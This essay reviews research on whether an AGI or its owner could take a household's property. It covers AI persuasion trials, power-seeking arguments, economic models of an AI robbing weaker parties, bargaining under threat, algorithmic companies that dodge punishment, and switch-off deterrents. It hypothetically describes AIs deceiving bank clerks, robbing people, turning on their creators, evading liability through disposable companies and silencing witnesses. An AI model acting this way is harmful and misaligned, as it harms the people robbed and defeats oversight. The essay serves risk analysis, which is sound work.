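The AI's lead depended on how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

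This supports premise 1 for one important skill, and it fits the weaker definition of AGI, under which an AI might be ahead only because of its speed. It also suggests that people might partly defend themselves by refusing to read more than a few sentences at a time, although nobody in the trial tried this.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants could give up at most a pound they had just received, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect may be different when the stakes are higher.

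The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who wanted lasting public support for taking other people's property would therefore probably have to keep talking to the public. But fading doesn't protect people against fraud, because a fraudster needs the victim to agree only once.

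The trial also gave the AI advantages it might not have elsewhere. Participants were paid for their time, and policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. All the persuaders were strangers to them, so a friend or family doctor might have done better than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that messaging services may check more strictly who is writing.

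### How far ahead anyone can plan

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering. But they think its lead will shrink as plans cover longer periods and involve more people, because the world is partly chaotic. For instance, advanced weather models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but over longer periods no model does much better than the seasonal average.

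Chaos severely limits how much further ahead better measurements let someone forecast. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add about another 20 days.

Delays that have nothing to do with thinking limit what better planning can achieve. If a project needs 10 days of thought and 90 days of waiting for experiments or deliveries, an infinitely fast thinker still needs 90 days. It could run several experiments at once, but doing so takes more equipment, so an AGI with few resources would gain least from its speed.

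Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future mayors about 0.6. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AGI, because voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons, and differences among people may reveal little about a system far outside the human range.

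They are also sceptical about manipulation, which they compare to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are evidence against this view, at least for adults who are willing to chat. A reader of their essay also objected that an AI would not need an advantage in every kind of long-term plan, because one successful plan would be enough.

Barak and Edelman consider the relevant opponents of an ambitious AI to be people with AI tools of their own (discussed in a section below). But their main argument is much stronger for humanity as a whole than for a single household. Taking over the world might require years of planning and the cooperation of many people. Emptying someone's bank account could take an afternoon, and it requires hacking, one of the skills in which they expect AI to be ahead.

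### Small forces that won

An attacker may also succeed without forecasting far ahead if it reacts well to events. Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a few Europeans defeated far larger powers this way in the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and little knowledge of the country, and defeated the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents who had more cannon than he did.

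Kokotajlo accepts that the conquistadors had better weapons but doesn't think weapons alone were enough. He also credits their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he suggests came from experience of earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that military takeover is largely a matter of convincing people to obey, and that each victory brings allies for the next battle. He concludes that an AI would not need godlike powers to win from a weak starting position.

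Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the essay that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Drawing on writers such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he pointed out that smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and most of the other leaders before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. He added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. People there had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He didn't explain what had changed his mind.

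Afonso's case is Kokotajlo's best answer to Barnett, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso wanted only the ports, not whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. The argument also depends on how many similar expeditions failed. In the essay, Kokotajlo doubts that there were many, but in the talk he estimates that between six and twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

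A bigger problem with the idea that small forces won is that they had many local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. A commenter on the talk, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, added that the peoples of Mexico were often enemies of one another and looked for allies against the strongest power nearby. On this account, Cortés and the Tlaxcalans, who joined him against the Aztecs, were using each other.

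Cortés started with very few resources and got the rest from people who had their own reasons to help him, so he didn't win with fewer resources. His case is quite good evidence that a small party can borrow resources, especially where people are already divided, but poor evidence that good plans can replace them. The same divisions could also work against an AGI if the people it recruited turned on it once they had what they wanted. Cortés avoided this, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

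Much of what protects a household depends on other people. A bank clerk can release its money, and a police officer can decide not to pursue its complaint. An AGI with fewer resources than the household could still get the household's money by deceiving the clerk.

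## Whether the advantage compounds

Premise 3 is that an AGI's advantage brings it or its owner more resources, which increase that advantage. For this to happen, the AGI or its owner must want more resources and gain them faster than other people do, for long enough to matter.

### Why almost any goal favours gaining resources

Stephen Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would develop subgoals of getting computing power, which it needs to run its algorithms, and money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. These subgoals would give it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro (2008) makes a similar argument about self-improvement. If a system changes its own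 software in a way that helps it reach its goals, the change is very valuable because it keeps helping for as long as the system exists.

Whether an AGI would seek more wealth is disputed only for AGIs that act for themselves. If an AGI has an owner, the owner can supply the motive, since many rich people already want to be richer.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that those who predict catastrophe have to show that AIs would seek permanent control over humanity, and that the usual arguments show only that power would be useful to AIs. He accepts that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

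This objection is weaker for individuals, because an AGI that was willing to rob people would threaten a household even if it had no wish to rule the world.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would be as single-minded as the chess robot. He discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system that has learned from writing on nearly every subject is much less likely to pursue a means instead of the goal in this way. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can tell what people consider monstrous. It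 is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could gain a lot by breaking a rule, since people are also better at describing rules than following them.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that gaining resources can take time away from other goals. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources. Gallow supposes that nobody knows what an AI wants, so he draws its desires at random and asks which choices it would make more often than chance. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

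Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. This reply works well for costs such as guilt or boredom, but less well for time. An AGI that could earn in an hour what a person earns in a year would give up much less time for whatever else it wanted to do.

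In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of Omohundro's claim. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more probable, and assumes the agent's goals are drawn at random. Suppose a narrow path lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, while a wide path lets it choose between A, B and C. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the wide path. Otherwise both paths lead to its favourite, so it picks one at random. It therefore takes the wide path two-thirds of the time.

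Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney proves that, if they do, an agent that maximises its expected utility will almost certainly choose to have more of them, and will take at least a small risk to get them. He admits that few real choices are so clear, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. In many such cases, we can't tell which choice gives the agent more power unless we know its goals. He thinks the prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

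One household's savings would not bring an AGI close to absolute power. Tarsney's result therefore gives more reason to expect an AGI to gather resources than to expect it to take them from any particular person, and the AGI might find it easier to earn them.

### When the strong can take from the weak

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that gains resources by force. He starts from the "jungle" economy that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007, where the stronger take from the weaker instead of buying. Gans ranks people by their strength *s*, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, gives each person resources *f*(*s*), and then adds one AI.

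His Proposition 1 is that the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every person and could still make use of the last unit of resources. The size of its lead makes no difference, so someone almost as strong as the AI loses as much as someone with no strength.

Gans recognises that a new AI would have neither resources nor strength, so he lets it buy strength. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*), and allows the AI to take the resources of everyone weaker than *y*. Its net gain is

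∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) *ds* − *c*(*y*).

The AI keeps adding strength as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the cost of the extra strength needed to take them. Proposition 2 shows that the AI will continue until it has taken everything if either of two conditions holds. The first is that *f*(*s*) is larger than *c*′(*s*), the cost of a little more strength, at every point in the ranking. The second is that *f*(*s*) never rises faster than *c*′(*s*) and is still larger at the top of the ranking.

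For example, suppose everyone has the same resources, *f*(*s*) = 1, and strength costs *c*(*s*) = *ks*²/2, so its marginal cost is *ks*. The AI's net gain is *y* − *ky*²/2. If *k* = 0.5, the marginal cost never exceeds 0.5, while the marginal gain is always 1. The AI takes everything, spends 0.25 on strength and nets 0.75. If *k* = 2, the marginal cost reaches 1 halfway up the ranking, so the AI stops there, having taken 0.5, spent 0.25 and netted 0.25. If it had continued to the top, it would have spent everything it took.

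When the AI stops halfway, the weaker half of the population loses everything and the stronger half nothing. The difficulty of gaining strength therefore protects only the people who are hardest to overpower, and ordinary households are unlikely to be among them.

The weakest people might still be safe if they have little to take. Suppose that stronger people own more, with *f*(*s*) = 2*s*, so total resources are the same as before. With *k* = 2.5, an AI would rob the weakest 40% if holdings were equal, but it would rob nobody under these unequal holdings, because at every point in the ranking the extra strength costs more than it brings in. With *k* = 1.5, inequality makes things worse. The AI would stop two-thirds of the way up the ranking if holdings were equal, but it takes everything when they are unequal, because the richest people are worth the expense.

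The model makes several assumptions in the AI's favour. People can't form coalitions, and they never buy more strength. The AI must also be able to rob the weakest person without spending anything, because it starts with nothing and can buy strength only with what it has already taken. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose an AI would start by persuading people or trading with them. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment makes persuasion a plausible way to start, though the sums were tiny.

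Gans also assumes that the AI uses up no resources when it uses the strength it has. Suppose each robbery brings in 1 but uses up 0.3, and that holdings are equal again. With *k* = 0.5, the AI still takes everything, but it nets 0.45 instead of 0.75. With *k* = 2, it robs the weakest 35% instead of the weakest half. If each robbery used up more than it brought in, the AI would rob nobody, however few resources it needed to gain strength. The $10 cost of robbing each bank account in the earlier example offered the same kind of protection, but it was far too small.

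### Why an AI might not build a stronger helper

Gans himself draws the hopeful conclusion that an AI that doesn't specialise in gaining power would not switch on one that does (Proposition 3). He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it would have to switch on one that specialises in gaining power. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would foresee that this helper would be more powerful than itself, would want power instead of paperclips, and would take its resources. It would leave the helper switched off, because it would have the same trouble controlling it as people have controlling AI. It would still build helpers to do research, because it could withhold resources from them.

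The assumption about self-improvement is doubtful. Gans defends it by pointing out that specialists usually do a task better, but this doesn't rule out other ways for an AI to improve. He accepts that if a single AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goals, Proposition 2 would apply again. An AI might also run many exact copies of itself. If every copy wanted there to be more paperclips and didn't mind which copy made them, the group would be stronger without any conflict over goals.

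The paperclip AI could try to build a helper whose goal was to hand over whatever it took. Gans thinks the helper could never be certain that its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it was needed, using up resources that the paperclip AI wanted. But the paperclip AI might accept some waste if it still received more than it could get alone.

The AGI might also gamble on a helper it could lose control of. Suppose it could earn 0.1 by trade or net 0.75 by using the helper, as in the example where strength took few resources to gain, but would get nothing if it lost control. If it cared only about its average gain, it would switch the helper on whenever its chance of keeping control was above about 13%. People who build AI systems without being sure they can control them are taking a similar gamble.

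Proposition 3 does not show that an owner with an obedient AGI would be restrained. The control problem arises only when the owner and the AGI have different goals, and an obedient AGI would gather power for its owner.

Gans argues that an AI with no power to take things would have to get all its resources through voluntary trade, and so could not make people worse off. This is true of the people it trades with, since they can refuse. But its human competitors could still be dispossessed, because they have no say in those trades.

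### Growing faster without taking anything

A party can also come to own most of the world's wealth simply by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it owns a share *p* of all wealth, and that its wealth grows each year at a rate *g* above everyone else's, with continuous compounding. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is also known as the odds of its share. The logarithm of these odds rises by *g* every year:

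ln[*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *gt*.

Going from 1% to 50% of the world's wealth takes ln(99)/*g* years, which is about 31 years if the gap *g* is 15 percentage points and under five if it is 100. Going from 50% to 99% takes just as long. Starting with a smaller share causes less delay than one might expect. A party with a millionth of the world's wealth would need about 92 years to reach half with a 15-point gap, or 14 years with a 100-point gap.

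If everyone else's wealth grows by 5% a year, they will be four to five times as rich after those 31 years, and a household could afford much better locks. But the leader's wealth would have grown 99 times as much as the household's, so the household would be much further behind if the leader spent some of that wealth on breaking in.

The formula assumes that the gap stays the same, and several things could shrink it:

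- **Falling returns.** The best investments run out. If the gap starts at 15 points and halves every five years, a party that starts with 1% never gets past about 3%.
- **Taxes and spending.** If taxes and the owner's spending take an extra 10% of the fortune each year, a 15-point gap falls to 5, and the 31 years become 92.
- **Rivals.** If ten equal companies start with 1% between them and all grow at the faster rate, together they own half of everything after 31 years, but each of them owns only 5%.

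A laboratory's revenue can also grow much faster than its owners' wealth. Suppose a laboratory sells $50 billion of services in a year and spends $60 billion on chips, electricity and staff. It has to raise $10 billion to keep going, and if it does so by selling shares, its founders own a smaller part of it. Suppliers and new investors might get most of the benefit of its growth.

### Whether capital would keep earning high returns

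A fortune can keep growing at the same rate only if capital (machines, buildings and other productive property) keeps earning high returns as it accumulates. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and get better returns on their investments. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI and robots.

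They explain the past by saying that capital needed workers. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as hammers piled up, each one earned less and the people who could use them earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. If robots could do all the work, extra capital would no longer need workers to operate it. Small differences in how much people save and what returns they get could then add up for generations.

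Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. For income in the United States it is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and got the same returns. They expect differences in saving and returns to push it higher. One reason is that privately held firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, compared with 8% in 2000, and usually only large investors can buy into them.

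Ordinary households would start from a poor position. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A household that lost its wages would have to live on the kind of capital that does worst under automation. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, so its owner would gain little.

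Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the jump from a rising capital share of income to a share of 100%. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the share, perhaps to 60% or 70%. It would reach 100% only if people were no longer better suited than machines to any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Unlimited growth would require returns that always cover depreciation and still leave savers the 3% to 5% a year that he thinks they need to be willing to wait. But rapid progress raises depreciation by making last year's machines obsolete. If a robot loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 5%, it has to earn 35% a year before anyone will build another.

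Albrecht has a good objection to the extreme forecast, but premise 3 doesn't depend on it. The gap between an owner and a household could become enormous even if workers still received a third of all income. His point about obsolescence matters more, because it suggests that an owner would have to keep spending heavily just to stay ahead.

Neither side's figures show how many people would own the capital. If 80,000 people out of eight billion owned everything in equal parts, the Gini coefficient for wealth would be 0.99999, but each owner would have only one part in 80,000. The other 79,999 might be able to restrain any one of them. Trammell and Patel describe how the group could shrink over a long enough time, as nearly everything went to those who started richest, saved the most, and took enough risk to grow quickly without going bankrupt. An heir who spent a fortune would have almost no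 chance of earning it back.

They recommend a steep tax on capital to prevent this, and think nearly every country would have to take part. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money in the second country, the second will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes one year. Albrecht replies that as long as people still work alongside machines, a tax on capital will hurt workers.

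In *Dos Capital*, Zvi objects to the whole discussion's assumption that people would still control the AIs, own most of the capital, and live under laws that protect property. He expects that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it because they would be the best investors. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

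If they are right, an AGI's owner would be no safer than anyone else, because the same law protects a billionaire's shares and a household's home, and without it the billionaire and the household would both be in Gans's jungle.

Zvi thinks people are often right to fear great wealth because it turns into power. A household that wants to protect itself has the same reason to care how rich its neighbours are. Inequality in itself does not trouble Zvi, who would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing in a world where other people owned galaxies.

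### Whether one party could outgrow everyone else

The share formula uses a fixed gap, but the gap might widen by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy where AI and robots do all the work and output can be spent on making more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size. If *k* = 0.01, two economies of sizes 2 and 1 start by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years, the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller to about 1.7, so the larger is six times as big instead of twice.

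Forethought, a research organisation, calls its conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. It also points out that if the other countries traded with one another, they would grow as a single large economy, so the leading country could outgrow them only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half, citing the eightfold rise in Britain's share during the industrial revolution.

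Forethought finds the objection that lagging countries can copy the leader most convincing. The leader has to discover each technology, but others can buy the product and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or steal the knowledge. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would leak much less once AIs did the research, because no human employees would know them. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

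A group that outgrew the rest of the world could itself split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could hold such a group together, and that a government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. In that last case, a household in the winning country would depend on what its government did with the wealth.

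Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, which is closer to the case of one owner. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's capacity for thinking. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. But the company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion.

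Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that speed, the company would need nearly nine years to catch up, even if nobody else built anything. In a later note, Forethought says that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already greatly improved its own software by then. It still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in before a company gained so much industrial power.

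A company with $1 trillion of capital would outmatch a household even if it never grew. Further growth would matter mainly because it could make the company too strong for the household's government to restrain. An AGI that started with nothing would need growth much more, and it would be easiest to stop early on, while it was still poor.

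## Whether a person could make an attack too costly

An AGI that wants more resources may still leave a household alone if the AGI would lose more in the robbery than it gained. The first part of premise 4 is that no individual can make an AGI lose that much. Models of conflict from economics and political science help to test this claim.

### The odds an attacker needs

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. He argues that whether such an AI attacks depends mainly on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. Call these values *C*, *W* and *F*, and let *p* be the AI's chance of success. Attacking is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, so the AI attacks only if

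*p* > (*C* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Suppose the AI values winning at 1 and failing at 0. If it values cooperating at 0.9, attacking is the better choice only when its chance of winning is above 90%. If it values cooperating at 0.001, any chance above one in a thousand is enough.

A harsher punishment for failure raises these thresholds, most of all when cooperating is worth little. If failing is worth −1 instead of 0, the AI that values cooperating at 0.9 needs a 95% chance of success instead of 90%, and the AI that values it at 0.001 needs just over 50% instead of 0.1%.

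In the earlier example of a $10,000 robbery and a $150,000 fine, the owner needs a chance of success above 93.75% for the robbery to be worth attempting. If the AGI could cut the risk of being traced from 10% to 1%, the fine would have to be at least $990,000 to deter the robbery. An AGI that is hard to trace therefore weakens deterrence even if the law stays the same.

Shulman draws a fairly hopeful conclusion for humanity as a whole, because an AI that is less likely to win has less reason to fight. The same reasoning gives a single household little protection. An AI might have a 5% chance of defeating humanity and a 99% chance of successfully robbing one family. If it valued cooperation half as much as winning in both cases, it would leave humanity alone and rob the family. The family would be safer if the robbery were likely to make the rest of humanity retaliate against the AI.

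He also suggests building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. Suppose cooperating would bring an AI a quarter of the resources that winning would. If it values every unit equally, it would attack only if its chance of winning were above 25%. If it values resources in proportion to their square root, a quarter of them is worth half as much as all of them, so its chance would have to be above 50%. An AI that had no use for more than the quarter would not attack, however likely it was to win. But a household has no influence over the goals laboratories give their systems, and most of what it could offer an AGI for cooperating would have to come from trade.

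An AI might also attack at poor odds because it expects to do even worse by waiting. Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines many laboratories building AIs that don't share human values. Because a more capable AI might act first, some turn on humanity even though they will probably fail. In Shulman's terms, competition between the AIs has lowered the value of cooperating. Kaj_Sotala adds that an AI might turn on its creators merely to gain more freedom and protect itself from stronger AIs. Such an AI would need money and computers quickly, and might look for them where defences were weakest.

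### What a threat can protect

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model. Two sides want the same resources, and fighting destroys a share *d* of them. If one side wins with probability *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole, so some peaceful division leaves both sides better off than a fight, as long as they agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal.

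The deal may still be terrible for the weaker side. Suppose a person's property is worth 1, an AGI would win a fight over it 99% of the time, and, for simplicity, the AGI's costs are subtracted directly from its expected winnings. If the fight would cost the AGI 0.01, fighting is worth 0.98 to it. It won't settle for less, so the person can keep at most 2%. If the person could impose a cost of 0.3, fighting would be worth only 0.69 to the AGI, and the person could keep up to 31%. To be sure of keeping everything, the person would have to impose a cost of 0.99, nearly as much as the property is worth.

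A household might therefore never suffer an attack and still hand over almost everything it owned, because it knew what would happen if it refused. It might keep even less than 2%, since with a 1% chance of winning it should accept any offer above 1%, and an AGI that bargained well would offer little more.

In Goldstein's version of the model, fighting reduces the value of the prize itself. This suggests that even a weak person could gain bargaining power by threatening to destroy the property before the AGI can take it. For example, somebody with digital money could threaten to delete the only copy of the key needed to spend it. If the person could reliably destroy half the prize, fighting would be worth 49.5% of the original prize to the AGI, and the person could keep up to 50.5%. The threat is easy to believe because people about to lose everything give up very little by carrying it out.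 But some property, such as land, can't be destroyed this way, and a person attacked without warning would have no time to destroy anything.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He thinks bargaining models don't apply when one side is far stronger, as when people step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's costs shrink as the gap grows. The gap between an AGI and a household could become that wide much sooner than the gap between an AGI and humanity, which is the case he has in mind. The arithmetic would still work, but the household would get almost nothing from a settlement. If the AGI would win 99.99% of the time, at a cost of 0.01% of the property's value, the household would keep at most 0.02% of its property.

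### Why fights happen anyway

People do fight, even though a deal would spare both sides the harm. One reason is that they disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the AGI knows it has a 99% chance of winning and will accept no less than 0.98, as before. The person wrongly believes they have a 20% chance of winning and keeping everything, and expects fighting to do them harm worth 0.05, so they will refuse any offer below 0.15. The two demands add up to 1.13, so no division can satisfy both.

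Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AIs. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a system would fight, and there have been no earlier wars with AIs to learn from. Many people may assume that an AI will always be docile and so feel certain they would win. Both sides also have reason to bluff.

In a dispute with a household, the AGI could probably estimate the household's savings and defences quite well, while the household might have no idea what the AGI could do. The AGI could easily demonstrate its abilities by moving one dollar out of the household's bank account and then moving it back. That might prevent a fight, but only by convincing the household to give up more. The household would find it harder to prove its own strength, because a hidden camera, for example, could deter the AGI only if the AGI knew about it, and then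 the AGI could try to disable it.

The other main reason for fighting is that a party that is growing more powerful may not be held to its promises. Suppose a person and an AGI are dividing an income of $10,000 a year for ten years. A fight would cost each of them $1,000, and the winner would get all the income from then on. This year they would be equally likely to win, but from next year the AGI would win 99% of the time.

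If the person fights now, they can expect $49,000, which is half of the $100,000, minus the $1,000 cost of fighting. If they wait, they can get at most $10,000 this year. Next year the AGI could expect $88,100 from fighting over the remaining $90,000, so it would leave the person no more than $1,900. Waiting is therefore worth at most $11,900. Both would do better by sharing the income equally for ten years, and the AGI would be willing to promise that now, but by next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

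Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state striking before a rival grew stronger. He notes Fearon's later argument that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually, but worries that AI abilities may jump suddenly. A household would have no lawful or practical way to strike first, so if power shifted against it, it would be more likely to face a series of worsening deals than a war.

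Even an AGI that had stopped growing could make repeated demands. Suppose a household owns $100,000, and a fight would cost the AGI $1,000 whatever was at stake. If the AGI had a 99% chance of winning, it could demand $98,000 and leave the household $2,000. It could then use the same threat to reduce the $2,000 to $1,020, and then to about $1,010. At that point a fight would cost the AGI as much as it could expect to win, so the household would keep an amount roughly equal to the damage it could do.

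Some concessions make the next demand harder to refuse. Goldstein discusses bargains over whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch. These are hard to settle because the outcome changes each side's power. A household that handed over its passwords in exchange for peace would have a similar problem. He also notes that enemies often limit wars by following rules that protect both sides, such as sparing each other's civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities for its enemy to spare, and a household could offer to spare even less than a state could.

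### Whether there is anyone to punish

Threats of prison and disgrace can restrain a human owner, but they may not work on an AGI that has no human owner. Yampolskiy (2018) explores this problem in *Human Indignity*, using the work of two legal scholars.

Shawn Bayern described a way for software to control a company without any human in charge. Somebody forms a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. Lynn LoPucki calls the result an algorithmic entity. If a company with a human controller plans a crime, the government can threaten to jail that person, and relatives can try to shame them out of it. An algorithmic entity has no human controller to jail or shame, so if it planned an armed attack, it would risk only the resources it used.

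LoPucki adds that such an entity could copy itself into a new company in as little as an hour and for as little as $70. If it had copies in three jurisdictions, a court could close one and seize the assets of another without affecting the third. Yampolskiy describes a company that could avoid responsibility for a crime by setting up a second company, which would commit the crime and then cease to exist.

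He goes too far in saying that the law could not punish these entities. They would own money and computers, which a court could seize if it found them. If Omohundro is right that resources help with almost any goal, an AGI would dislike losing them. But it could limit the loss in advance. An AGI that kept $1 million in each of three countries would lose a third of its money to a court order in one of them. If it committed the crime through a separate company that held $1,000, it might lose only that.

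An owner might try to escape punishment in the same way. LoPucki points out that people can limit their liability by giving an algorithm a general goal, such as making money, and giving up control of it at launch. But an owner who really gave up control couldn't tell the AGI to stop or change its plans. The owner would also need some link to the company to collect the profits, and the police might be able to follow that link.

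Great wealth also weakens some punishments. A $150,000 fine takes half of what a person with $300,000 owns, but only 0.00015% of a $100 billion fortune. Prison deters the very rich better than a fine does, because they lose as much time to a one-year sentence as anyone else. But a household can't imprison anyone, so it would have to complain to the police or tell a newspaper and depend on them to act. It would also have to argue against an owner whose AGI might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

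### Threatening to switch an AGI off

An AGI without an owner still needs machines to run on, so people could threaten to take them away. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes using this threat to deter even a superintelligence. Every device would have features for finding and deleting the AI, on hardware separate from the main processor so that the AI could not rewrite them. There would also be switches that operate automatically if nobody was left to use them or if anything tampered with them. An AI that cooperated could leave a backup in a protected shelter, giving it an incentive to obey.

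The plan requires encryption that the AI can't break and preparations on devices all over the world. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that people would have to physically destroy some machines. If all this worked, whoever controlled the switches would hold the deterrent. One person can unplug their own computer, but that threatens only a copy of the AI running on it.

A person who noticed an AGI breaking the law could threaten to tell the company whose servers it used. The AGI might lose far more this way than the person could take from it directly. But the threat would also give the AGI a reason to silence that person. The person could reduce this danger by arranging for the evidence to go out automatically unless they stopped it. Even then, the threat works only if somebody believes the evidence and can find enough copies of the AGI.

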